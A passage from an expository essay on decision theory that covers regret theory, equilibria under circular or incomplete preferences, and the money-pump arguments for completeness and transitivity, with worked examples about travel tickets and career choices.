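Each bet gives an equal chance of $10, $20 and $30, so anyone who follows expected utility is indifferent between them. Suppose the regret-averse person counts a $10 difference as 1 and a $20 difference as 4. Compared with Y, bet X is $10 worse on red, $10 worse on white and $20 better on blue. The weighted differences average (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, so she prefers X. By the same calculation, she prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

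The theory therefore implies a cycle in a particular direction. If we change every gain in the table to an equal loss, the cycle reverses. Loomes and Taylor (1992) designed an experiment to test for this reversal. Random mistakes would give no particular reason to expect opposite directions for gains and losses, so circular preferences can yield more specific predictions than random mistakes would. A separate section covers later experiments on whether people's cycles have the cause the theory proposes.

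Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory and SSB utility coincide when the outcomes of the two lotteries are independent. In the example, the outcomes are not independent, because the same ball decides all three bets. If someone drew a separate ball for each bet, the person would be indifferent between the bets.

Regret theory at first covered only choices between two options. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) acknowledge that cycles raise the question of how people choose from three or more, and they propose a generalisation to address it. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derives a form of the theory from axioms similar to those the statistician Leonard Savage used for expected utility, but without transitivity. For larger menus, he lets a person's preference between two actions depend on what else is available.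 This makes predictions possible, but an observer can no longer infer the choice from three options by asking about pairs.

### Equilibrium without transitivity

The friend's one-move game had no equilibrium because, whatever she chose, she wanted to change her choice. If she has SSB preferences and can randomise, her unbeaten lottery is an equilibrium. In *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences*, Fishburn and Rosenthal (1986) proved that, with randomisation, every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if all the players have SSB preferences. Their proof closely follows Nash's. They note that randomising not only hides a player's choice from opponents, as in matching pennies, but also gives a player with circular preferences a choice she doesn't want to change.

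Other theorems assume continuity and convexity instead of a formula for the strength of preference. Preferences are convex if someone who prefers both x and y to z also prefers every mixture of x and y to z. According to a 1971 theorem by the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, which Brandl and Brandt cite, a person with continuous and convex preferences has an unbeaten option on any menu that is closed and bounded and contains every mixture of its members, even if her preferences are circular. A menu of three cities lacks these mixtures, but the set of all lotteries over the cities meets all three conditions.

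Economists extended this result from one person to many. Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1974 that markets can have an equilibrium without transitive preferences, as Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) recount in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*. His result assumes that preferences are continuous and convex and that consumers always want more of something. In 1975 Shafer and Sonnenschein proved a similar theorem for games whose players need not have complete or transitive preferences. Reny (2015), in *Equilibrium in discontinuous games without complete or transitive preferences*, extended their theorem to some games in which a small change of strategy can cause a sudden change in the outcome. His conditions still exclude the standard model of two firms that compete on price.

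Becker and colleagues apply these ideas to assigning one object to each of several people, such as rooms in a shared house. Everyone gets an equal budget of artificial money to buy chances of getting each object. If preferences are continuous and convex, there are always prices at which demand matches supply, and nobody prefers another person's chances to their own.

But the result may be wasteful. In their example, two people prefer a to b and b to c, while a third prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c. One equilibrium gives the third person an even chance of b or c. Giving him c for certain would keep him as satisfied and leave more of b for the other two, who would both be better off. When people maximize expected utility, a market of this kind can always avoid such waste if those who are indifferent between several affordable lotteries buy the cheapest.

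Convexity is a substantial assumption. Suppose the photographer has complete and transitive preferences and thinks waiting at the front door and waiting at the back are equally good, but dislikes tossing a coin between them. He will then never randomise, and without randomising their game has no equilibrium. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, showed that equilibrium can fail to exist for this reason in ordinary games, and judged from the experimental evidence that the convexity required is unlikely to hold in most applications. *Equilibrium with non-convex preferences* (2025) notes that market theorems that don't assume completeness or transitivity still require some form of convexity, and gives a simple economy where equilibrium may not exist without it.

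*Choice-Nash Equilibria* (Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer, 2002) describes players without using preferences. Each player has a rule that lists the acceptable strategies for each thing the others might do. An equilibrium exists if the list is never empty, contains every mixture of its members, and has no sudden jumps as the others' strategies change. These conditions cover both players with SSB preferences and players who follow a fixed procedure, so an equilibrium can exist even when preferences are not transitive.

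Circular preferences therefore do not always prevent prediction. But if an observer knows only which option a person prefers in each pair, he cannot predict which she will choose when offered all the options in a cycle, and he cannot be sure that a game with those outcomes has an equilibrium. To do better, he needs more information, such as the order in which she will receive offers or the strength of her preferences. Even if he knows the strengths, he may be able to predict only the probability of each choice, and only if she is willing to randomise.

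## Incomplete preferences in games, and whether they are irrational

A graduate is deciding whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. She has thought hard about both and prefers neither, yet she would not call them equally good. If she cannot rank them, her preferences are incomplete.

She is not obviously making a mistake. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought that other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality, and asked whether a rational person has to compare every pair of lotteries. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage and the economists Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among those who have rejected completeness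 as a requirement of rationality. It also mentions a common defence of the axiom, that people do make choices in the end, but the graduate could do that by tossing a coin.

### The small-improvement test

The graduate's lack of a preference could be indifference or incomparability. To find out which, suppose the law career paid $1,000 a year more. She would prefer the better-paid law career to the original. If she were indifferent between the original law career and the clarinet, then by transitivity she would also prefer the better-paid law career to the clarinet. If she still has no preference between the better-paid law career and the clarinet, she was not indifferent between the original two.

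Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being unable to choose between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

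The test relies on transitivity, which the coffee drinker violates because he cannot taste differences of less than 50 grains. The graduate might likewise notice only large differences in how good a career is, and so be indifferent between the clarinet and each of the two law careers. A second raise can rule this out. Suppose she prefers each of the three law careers to those that pay less, but cannot rank any of them against the clarinet. The drinker could not have the same pattern of preferences over four cups of coffee. If he can taste each of two additions of sugar, the first and third cups differ by at least 100 grains, so no fourth cup can be less than 50 grains from both. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which this test and two similar ones reveal incompleteness.

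Another explanation is that the graduate has a complete ranking but is unsure what it is. She might greatly prefer law or greatly prefer the clarinet, and if she can't tell which, another $1,000 won't settle her choice. On this explanation, she must be unsure about her own preferences. If she were unsure only about how the careers would turn out, each career would be a lottery, and someone who could rank all lotteries would either already prefer one career or be indifferent, in which case the raise would decide it.

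The test cannot separate the two diagnoses, because they lead to the same answers. More reflection or a trial year in each career might. If she is merely unsure, she should eventually discover her ranking, whereas if the careers are incomparable she could know everything about both and still be unable to rank them. Hesitation alone is also no proof of incompleteness. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, compares a person to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work one out when someone asks. On his view, completeness requires only that she would arrive at a ranking if she compared the options. (Experimenters have tried to measure how often people cannot, as a later section describes.)

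### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function can represent the graduate's preferences, but a set of functions can. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high a number.

Suppose she scores law 3 for income and 1 for enjoyment, and the clarinet 1 for income and 2 for enjoyment. If income has weight w and enjoyment has weight 1 − w, the two careers are worth

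law: 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w

clarinet: w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w

Law is better if w is above 1/3. She is sure only that w lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so some of her utility functions favour law and others favour the clarinet. A raise that lifts the income score for law to 3.2 still leaves her without a preference, because at w = 0.2 law is worth 1.44 and the clarinet 1.8. If the score reaches 5, the two are equal at w = 0.2 and law is better at every higher weight in her range, so she prefers law. An observer who knows her range of weights can therefore predict how large a raise would make her prefer law.

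Bich and Laraki (2015), in *Abstract Economies with Endogenous Sharing Rules*, note that such a set of functions exists for any transitive preferences, complete or not, provided that each option is at least as good as itself. The set has one function for each option z, which gives 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x gets a 1 whenever y does. Conversely, suppose x scores at least as high as y on every function. The function for y gives y a 1, because y is at least as good as itself. So it gives x a 1 too, which means that x ≽ y.

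### Equilibrium without a full ranking

The definition of Nash equilibrium still works when preferences are incomplete. It requires only that no player prefer the outcome she would get by deviating, and a player who cannot rank that outcome against her current one does not prefer it.

A completion of a player's preferences is a full ranking that keeps all the preferences she already has and fills in the gaps. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, proved that we can find exactly the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences by completing the players' preferences in every possible way and collecting the equilibria of all the resulting games.

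One half of the theorem follows from the last step of Le Roux's proof, which shows that if no player wants to deviate after the gaps in preferences are filled, none wanted to before. The other half starts with an equilibrium of the original game. Each player's preferences can be completed so that only outcomes she already prefers to the equilibrium outcome rank above it. This never contradicts her existing preferences, because if she prefers y to the equilibrium outcome and finds z at least as good as y, then by transitivity she also prefers z to the equilibrium outcome, so z can rank above it too. Since no player can deviate to an outcome she prefers, none can deviate to one that ranks above the equilibrium outcome, so it is also an equilibrium of the completed game.

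Suppose the graduate (Row) chooses between law (A) and the clarinet (B) while her partner (Column) leases a flat near either the law firm (L) or the concert hall (R). He only wants the flat to be near her work. Each cell shows her scores for income and enjoyment, followed by his utility.

| | Partner: near the law firm (L) | Partner: near the concert hall (R) |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduate: law (A)** | (3, 1), 1 | (3, 1), 0 |
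| **Graduate: clarinet (B)** | (1, 2), 0 | (1, 2), 1 |

If w is above 1/3, she chooses law and the only equilibrium is (A, L). If w is below 1/3, the only equilibrium is (B, R). Since she considers weights on both sides of 1/3 possible, both outcomes are equilibria of the original game. The other two outcomes are not, because her partner would want a different flat.

Trying each weight in turn finds every equilibrium here, but it doesn't always. Suppose she could also do legal work for an orchestra, which scores 1.8 for income and 1.4 for enjoyment. Law beats this job if w is above 0.25, and the clarinet beats it if w is below about 0.43, so it is not best at any weight. Yet she prefers neither career to it, because it is better than law at w = 0.2 and better than the clarinet at w = 0.6. The orchestra job can therefore be part of an equilibrium, which an observer who tried each weight would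 miss. Some completion of her preferences puts the job first, as Bade's theorem requires, but no weighted sum of her scores gives that ranking.

Bade shows that weighted sums are enough to find all the equilibria if the players' preferences have a concave representation, an assumption that rules out cases like this one. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) describes a method that finds them all without this assumption. The paper applies it to two competing firms whose owners want profit and whose managers want revenue, and finds an equilibrium that weighted sums do not give.

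Lotteries raise another difficulty. Tossing a coin between law and the clarinet gives average scores of 2 and 1.5, both higher than the orchestra job's. If the graduate judges lotteries by their average scores, she prefers the coin toss to the orchestra job, even though she prefers neither law nor the clarinet to that job. Lederman finds this preference hard to accept, because she will end up with one of the results, not with the lottery. He proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids it: a person who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He proves that, given some other plausible assumptions, this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. The choice between the two axioms affects predictions, since a graduate who judges lotteries by their averages will no longer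 settle for the orchestra job if she can toss a coin.

### Wider predictions

Equilibrium assumes that each player correctly expects what the others will do, but the graduate's partner may have no basis for such an expectation. *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences* (Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen, 2015) makes a weaker assumption. It assumes only that each player considers a set of strategies the others might play, and avoids any strategy of her own if another would give her a better outcome against every strategy in that set. The rationalizable strategies are those that remain possible when all the players reason this way and know that the others do too. In a finite game, an observer can find them by removing the strategies that fail this test, testing the ones that are left, and repeating until no more can be removed.

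In the career game, this crosses out nothing, so the observer cannot even exclude the two outcomes in which the partner rents the wrong flat. If he learns that w is above 1/3, he can cross out the clarinet and then the flat near the concert hall, which leaves (A, L). Kokkala and colleagues prove that learning more about players' preferences never makes a new strategy rationalizable. An observer who uses only the preferences he is sure of may therefore make a vague prediction, but he will not exclude a strategy that would be rationalizable if he knew more.

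They show how much the prediction can widen in a game between two firms that each want both profit and sales. Each unit costs 1 to make and sells for 2 minus the firms' total output. A firm values sales only if it does not make a loss. Both firms value a unit of profit at least as much as α units of sales, but cannot give an exact exchange rate between the two. If α is more than 1, each firm's rationalizable outputs range from 1/3 − 1/(3α) to 1/3 + 2/(3α).

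| What the observer knows about both firms | Rationalizable output of each firm |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the exchange rate | 0 to 1 |
| A unit of profit is worth at least 2 units of sales | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| A unit of profit is worth at least 10 units of sales | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Only profit matters | 0.33 |

So incompleteness widens a prediction without making one impossible, and the prediction narrows steadily as the gaps in the firms' preferences shrink.

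It can matter whether the player's own preferences are incomplete or the observer only has incomplete knowledge of them. In another of their examples, a player has strategies 1, 2 and 3, and her opponent plays L or R. Write 1L for the outcome when she plays 1 and the opponent plays L. She prefers 1R to 1L and 1L to 3L. She also prefers 2L to 2R and 2R to 3R, but cannot rank any outcome in the first chain against any in the second. Strategy 3 is then rationalizable, because she prefers strategy 1 to it only when the opponent plays L, and strategy 2 to it only when the opponent plays R. In the other two comparisons, she cannot rank the outcomes.

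Yet strategy 3 is not rationalizable under any completion of her preferences. If she ranks 2L above 3L, strategy 2 beats strategy 3 against both L and R. If she does not, she ranks 1R above 3L, 3L at least as high as 2L, and 2L above 3R, so strategy 1 beats strategy 3 against both. An observer who knows that she has a complete ranking can therefore rule out strategy 3 without knowing what the ranking is, but he cannot rule it out if she is unable to rank the outcomes.

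Backward induction can fail when preferences are incomplete. Suppose the graduate can accept a law job now, or wait a year and then choose between a better-paid law job and the clarinet. We begin with next year's choice. She prefers neither option, so we might suppose she would choose the clarinet. This year's choice is then between the law job and the clarinet. She again prefers neither, so we might suppose she takes the law job. But that is not an equilibrium, because she could have waited and taken the better-paid one. The method fails because it compares this year's job only with the option we happened to pick for next year. Le Roux notes that Krieger found this problem in 2003 in games where players have several criteria, and proved that those games still have equilibria. Completing her preferences first, as in Le Roux's own proof, avoids the problem here, because every completion ranks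 the better-paid law job above the current one.

### The money-pump argument for completeness

The same three options appear in an argument that incomplete preferences are irrational. Call the law career A, the clarinet B, and a law career with slightly lower pay A−. The graduate holds A and swaps it for B, since she does not prefer A to B. She then swaps B for A−, since she does not prefer B to A−. Neither trade went against her preferences, but she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. Thornley credits this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

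The graduate's preferences allow both trades but don't require either, so she may never lose anything. Gustafsson considers this too weak to be a plausible way of exploiting anyone, and constructs a series of offers that he thinks would force her to pay. He first argues for a rule of precaution. Suppose she can have X now, or wait and choose between Y and a slightly worse version of X, called X−. She does not prefer Y to either version of X. Gustafsson argues that she should take X now, in four steps:

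1. Waiting and then taking X− is an irrational sequence of choices, because she knowingly ends up with X− when she could have had X.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational and there is nothing wrong with the person's beliefs or preferences, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that are still open. Once she has waited, X is gone and she does not prefer Y to X−, so taking X− is not irrational. The mistake must have been to wait.
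4. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact do later. Waiting is therefore irrational even if she would go on to take Y.

Now suppose she holds A and knows that an exploiter will make her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. He offers to swap A for A−, then for A−− (which is slightly worse than A−), then for B, and finally for B− (which is slightly worse than B). She can keep A by refusing all four.

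She reasons backwards from the last offer, B−. She can't rank it against A, so she might accept it. If she refuses B, she risks ending up with B− and has no chance of anything she prefers to B, so the rule of precaution requires her to accept B. When he offers A−−, she foresees that refusing will lead to B, which she can't rank against A−−, so she might take A−−. If she refuses A− at the start, she risks ending up with A−− and has no chance of anything she prefers to A−. The same rule requires her to accept A−, so she pays to keep A when she could have kept it for free.

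Besides the four premises behind the rule of precaution, the argument has six more:

- People who have made no irrational choice so far can use backward induction to predict what they will do.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If someone cannot rank two options, at least one of them could get slightly worse without creating a preference. Gustafsson treats this as part of the meaning of incomparability.
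- If one of the two options could get slightly worse in this way, so could the other.
- Someone could actually face this series of offers.
- If certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are always irrational, however unlikely the situation is.

### A policy that prevents the loss

Thornley replies that the graduate can protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. In Chang's version, she may swap A for B, but she will then refuse A− because she has turned down A. In Gustafsson's version, she will refuse B− if she has turned down B. She therefore knows she can refuse every offer and keep A, and has no reason to pay at the start.

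The policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards. Suppose that she has turned down A, must choose between C and D, and prefers C, but the policy requires her to take D. The policy rules out C because C is worse than A. Since D is worse than C, D is also worse than A by transitivity. Both options are therefore worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and taken A.

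Gustafsson anticipates a similar reply. He argues that once she has given up A, the loss is a sunk cost and should not affect what she does next. Only her preferences between the options still open should guide her, and she has no preference between B and A−. He also considers someone who is certain that she will follow a tie-breaking rule, and points out that his argument for precaution does not depend on what she expects to do.

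But the usual objection to considering sunk costs is that it makes people act against their preferences, for example by sitting through a film they hate because they paid for the ticket. Thornley's policy avoids this because it decides only between options that the person does not rank. The rule of precaution also seems unreasonable for someone who knows she will keep A, since she would be giving something up to avoid a mistake she isn't going to make. The money pump is a problem for people with incomplete preferences who ignore what they have turned down, but it does not show that incomplete preferences are themselves irrational.

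Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. In his version of the policy, a person considers the plans that are still open and acceptable to her, and follows one that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. He proves that someone who combines this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even if chance affects what happens. The rule adapts one from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, and requires slightly less than transitivity. There must be no chain in which each option is at least as good as the next, the last is at least as good as the first, and at least one of these preferences is strict. The coffee drinker's preferences contain such a chain, so the result does not apply to him.

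Thornley and Petersen are mainly interested in artificial agents, which a designer could build to follow such a policy. The proofs also apply to people, but they don't show that people follow the policy.

### Whether the policy amounts to a complete ranking

Under this policy, an observer can be sure that the graduate will refuse A− if she has given up A for B. Someone with the same preferences who has B but never had the chance to take A might accept A−. To predict their choices, the observer has to know what each of them has turned down as well as what they prefer.

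The graduate now acts as if she ranked B above A−, so the policy might complete her preferences in practice. In the published discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objects that someone who follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if her preferences were complete. The objection has some merit. If she ends up with an outcome that was unbeaten among those available, some completion of her preferences ranks it first, by the construction we used for Bade's theorem. After she has chosen, an observer can therefore always find a complete ranking that explains her choice.

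But he cannot tell beforehand which ranking it will be. Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. We can predict where it will end up only once it starts walking, and it may choose differently the next time. Similarly, the graduate choosing between law, better-paid law and the clarinet may pick the clarinet today and better-paid law when she faces the same choice again. A strict preference for the clarinet would not explain this, nor would indifference between the clarinet and both law careers, because she prefers one of those careers to the other.

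Unforeseen options can make her behave more like someone with a complete ranking. If she turns down a career without knowing what will come up later, the policy then stops her from accepting anything worse than that career. Petersen proves that only a limited number of gaps in her ranking can close this way, however many choices she faces, so some sets of options always remain unranked.

If Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, that also weakens some of his other arguments. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete, though the one against circular preferences does not.

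## Money pumps: the argument against circular preferences and the attempts to exploit people

Suppose the friend who prefers Havana to Paris, Paris to Venice, and Venice to Havana already has a ticket to Havana. Her travel agent offers to swap it for a ticket to Venice if she pays him $1. She prefers Venice, so she pays. He makes two more offers, and she accepts both for the same reason.

| Swap | Ticket she now holds | Total she has paid |
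|---|---|---|
| Havana for Venice | Venice | $1 |
| Venice for Paris | Paris | $2 |
| Paris for Havana | Havana | $3 |

She has her original ticket and $3 less. If her preferences stay the same, the agent can start again, and after 100 rounds he will have $300. Many philosophers and economists have concluded from this money pump that circular preferences are irrational.

The idea comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), who credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. In their example, a department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate professor and associate to assistant, because each time the higher rank outweighs $500. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because $1,000 outweighs the rank.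 He pays the department head $25 to be an associate instead of an assistant professor, and another $25 to be a full professor. The department head then points out that he would rather be an assistant professor. Gustafsson (2022) traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 paper by the psychologists Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips.

Mr. S. has a sensible reason for each preference. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives another example of how sensible reasons can lead to a cycle. People can save time by walking across a beautiful lawn. One more crossing never does visible damage, so one crossing seems better than none, two better than one, and so on. But after enough crossings the lawn is ruined, and everyone would prefer that nobody had crossed it. The money-pump argument is meant to show that such preferences are irrational even if each comparison looks reasonable.

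### What the argument assumes

The money pump works only if the friend is willing to pay for what she prefers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so some payment is small enough to be worth making. A possible exception is someone who always puts money first and uses the destination only to break ties. She would not pay a cent to go to Paris instead of Venice, even though she prefers Paris. But the agent could ask for her window seat instead of money, if she cares less about the seat than about where she goes.

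The total paid must also stay small enough that the friend still wants each swap. At the last swap, the friend has to prefer Havana with $3 less to Paris with $2 less.

The argument assumes that her preferences don't change between offers. Someone who buys skis every autumn and sells them at a loss every spring also keeps paying to return to where she started, but she isn't irrational, because she wants skis only in winter. Davidson and his co-authors treat the same option at two different times as two different options, so a change of mind doesn't count as a cycle. They would withdraw their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind about the first and third jobs after making his first two choices. The argument therefore applies to someone who has all three preferences at once, which is hard to observe because people make their choices one after another.

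The friend could also object to how the agent describes the outcomes. She may prefer Havana to Paris in general, but prefer Paris to "Havana, after paying for a ticket I could have kept for free". If so, she refuses the last swap. This objection needs a limit for the same reason as distinguishing a good steak from a poor one to explain the diner's choices. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. He argues that it requires indifference here, because the chance to keep Havana for free has gone and should no longer matter. His reply depends on a judgment about what people may reasonably care about, which a theory that requires only consistency cannot supply.

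### Seeing the trades coming

The agent's scheme worked because the friend considered each swap on its own. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that the value of a package of trades need not equal the sum of the values of the trades in it. The friend would pay $1 for each swap separately, but she would not pay $3 for all three together, because they would leave her with the ticket she already has.

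He can avoid this by making the offers one at a time. But Schick thought that someone who sees what is coming can still stop the pump, and wrote that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders" (quoted in Rabinowicz). If the friend does not know what is coming, her loss proves little, because even a perfectly rational person can lose money to someone who knows more than she does. A convincing pump therefore has to work even if she knows the whole series of offers in advance.

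Suppose she does know, and that the agent stops as soon as she refuses a swap. She can use backward induction:

1. If she reaches the third offer, she will swap Paris for Havana, since she prefers Havana even with the extra dollar.
2. At the second offer, taking Paris would therefore lead to Havana with $3 less. She prefers Venice with $1 less, so she will refuse.
3. At the first offer, taking Venice means keeping Venice. She prefers it to Havana, so she accepts.

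A person with foresight accepts the first trade here and refuses the second, so she pays once and gets something she prefers to her original ticket. Some say she would refuse the first trade, but she would do that only if she preferred Havana with $3 less to Venice with $1 less. She would then foresee accepting all the later swaps, so she would keep Havana for free. She avoids the pump in both cases.

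### An exploiter who does not give up

For some years, many philosophers thought that the argument failed against people with foresight. Rabinowicz was one of them until 1997, when he found a pump that works against people who reason backwards. The agent makes exactly three offers. If the friend accepts a swap, he offers her the next city in the cycle. If she refuses, he repeats the offer.

What she ends up with depends only on how many swaps she accepts:

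| Swaps accepted | Final ticket | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Havana | $0 |
| 1 | Venice | $1 |
| 2 | Paris | $2 |
| 3 | Havana | $3 |

She prefers each row to the one above it, but she prefers the first row to the last. At the third offer, no more offers will follow and accepting moves her down one row, so she will accept whatever the agent proposes. At the second offer, she knows she will accept the third. Accepting now leaves her one row lower than refusing, so she accepts. At the first offer, she knows she will accept both of the others. Refusing would give her Paris with $2 less, and accepting would give her Havana with $3 less, which she prefers. She accepts all three and pays $3 for the ticket she started with.

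In the original pump, refusing a swap ended the series, so she could stop at a city she liked. Now, if she refuses, she gets the same offer again. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences.

The argument still has one weakness. To decide about the first offer, the friend has to predict what she would do if she refused it. But according to backward induction, refusing it would be irrational, and it is unclear why she should trust herself to choose rationally after that. If she doubts it, she can no longer be sure that refusing leads to Paris, and the reasoning fails.

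### Paying at the outset

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this weakness by reversing the order of the offers and stopping as soon as the friend accepts one. The first offer is to pay $1 to keep what she has, and the others are free.

```
Offer 1: pay $1 and keep Havana
 ├─ accepts ── Havana, with $1 less
 └─ refuses ── Offer 2: swap Havana for Paris
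                ├─ accepts ── Paris
                └─ refuses ── Offer 3: swap Havana for Venice
                               ├─ accepts ── Venice
                               └─ refuses ── Havana
```

At the third offer, she would take Venice over Havana. At the second, she would take Paris, because refusing would lead to Venice. The first offer is therefore a choice between Havana with $1 less and Paris. She prefers Havana, so she pays $1 to keep a ticket she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

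Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can reach this result by assuming only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as she has made no irrational choice. They need not assume that she would stay rational after one. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. She would then still trust herself at the second. If refusing that one were rational too, she would expect to take Venice at the third. But she could have had Paris, which she prefers, so refusing the second offer would not be rational after all. She would therefore accept Paris. Refusing the first offer would then give her Paris when she could have had Havana for $1, which she prefers. So refusing the first offer is not rational either, and she has to pay the $1.

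They also describe a version in which the friend loses more than a million dollars. The agent plans a series of offers that repeats the cycle, with the price falling by one cent each time. The first offer is to keep Havana for $1,000,000.02, and the last, the 100,000,002nd, is Venice for one cent. If the friend is always willing to pay one cent more for the city she prefers in a pair, she reasons backward from the last offer and accepts the first. This requires her preferences to stay the same however much she has to pay, which the $1 version does not. Many people who had lost a million dollars might stop caring which city they visited.

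### Sticking to a plan

Perhaps the friend should choose a plan and follow it, instead of predicting her own choices. In the original pump, she might plan to accept two swaps and end up in Paris. But once she has the ticket to Paris, the agent will offer Havana for another dollar, and she will accept if she considers only the two tickets in front of her. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that the plan may even be a good one by a rule that excludes paying for Havana when she could have it for free. The rule no longer excludes paying once she can't get Havana for free.

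The philosopher Edward McClennen therefore recommended resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute person picks a plan with an acceptable outcome and carries it out, even if her earlier preferences would have favored abandoning it at some step. McClennen held that committing to the plan changes her preferences, so she does not act against them by carrying it out. She would come to prefer Paris to Havana with $3 less.

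She can be resolute only if she finds some outcome acceptable. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if some of its options are acceptable when all are available, and vicious if none are. The friend might find all three cities equally acceptable when she can choose any of them, because each wins one of the three comparisons. Her cycle would then be benign, and she could plan to go to Paris. If it is vicious, she has no plan to be resolute about. Rabinowicz's own pump works against people with either kind of cycle if they use backward induction.

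The graduate with incomplete preferences could avoid exploitation more easily. Her policy, never to choose an option worse than one she had turned down, affected only choices between careers she could not rank. If the friend adopts that policy in the last pump, she can refuse Paris because it is worse than Havana with $1 less, which she has already turned down. But she must then refuse Venice because it is worse than Paris. That leaves her with Havana, although she prefers Venice and could have had it. She can keep her dollar only by acting against a preference or changing it. The money-pump argument against circular preferences is therefore stronger than the one against incomplete preferences.

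Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies to resolute choice too. Rabinowicz has a different objection to McClennen. He thinks the ability to stick to plans is useful, but that people have it to different degrees and that rationality does not require it. If someone can't control her later choices, she has to take that into account when deciding what to do now.

### Does a sure loss prove irrationality?

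Rabinowicz accepts that people with circular preferences can be exploited, but he doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. He thinks we have to ask whether a person's attitudes serve her well and also whether she has good grounds for them.

He compares the friend with someone who expects to be brainwashed. In a simplified version of his example, a woman has good evidence today that a claim is 75 percent likely to be true, and knows that brainwashing will lower her estimate to 50 percent by tomorrow. Today a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $15 that pays $20 if the claim is true. Tomorrow he will give her $10 for a promise to pay him $20 if it is true. Each bet is fair by her estimate on the day, but together they cost her $5 whether or not the claim is true. Refusing the first bet won't stop her from taking the second, so a small bonus will persuade her to accept today. It would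 still be absurd to tell her to lower her estimate today to match tomorrow's.

In another of Rabinowicz's examples, a married couple share their money and have a holiday booked in Havana. The wife prefers Paris to Havana and Havana to Venice, while the husband prefers Venice to Paris. If each can trade without the other's consent, an exploiter can charge the wife to swap Havana for Paris, the husband to swap Paris for Venice, and the wife to swap Venice for Havana. The couple pay three times and end up with the holiday they started with, although neither has circular preferences or makes an irrational choice. Rabinowicz suggests that one person's choices at different times can be related in a similar way.

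These examples show that a sure loss does not always come from an irrational attitude. But in each, the loss comes from a conflict between two points of view: today's and tomorrow's, or the wife's and the husband's. The friend has only one point of view and doesn't expect it to change, so her loss is harder to excuse. Rabinowicz himself notes this difference for the brainwashing case. Gustafsson adds that the argument is a criticism of the preferences that prevent her from keeping Havana for free, not of her decision to pay $1 at the outset, which is sensible given what she would do later.

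The argument gives her a good reason to wish for different preferences, at least if she is likely to meet such an agent. We can conclude that her present preferences are irrational only if we also assume that no reasons for her three comparisons could outweigh the possibility of such a loss. People who find the reasons in the lawn example compelling may reject this assumption.

### Indifference that is not transitive

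Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows only that preferences should not be circular, and the coffee drinker's are not. Davidson and his co-authors argue that someone like him would exchange the best option for the worst through a series of swaps between options he is indifferent between, which contradicts his belief that the best is better. But he does not have to accept a swap when he is indifferent.

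A small payment could persuade someone to swap one option for another he likes equally. Suppose he prefers coffee without sugar, has a cup of it, and cannot taste differences of less than 50 grains. An exploiter gives him one cent to swap it for a cup with 30 grains, and another cent to swap that for a cup with 60. He can taste the difference between 60 grains and none, so he pays five cents to get the first cup back, and has lost three cents. This assumes that a cent is enough to decide a choice between two cups that taste the same to him. That is plausible for coffee, but it doesn't follow from indifference unless his preferences already satisfy some form of transitivity. He might also refuse the second swap if he foresees the loss. The argument against intransitive indifference therefore needs more assumptions than the argument against cycles.

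### From how people should choose to how they do choose

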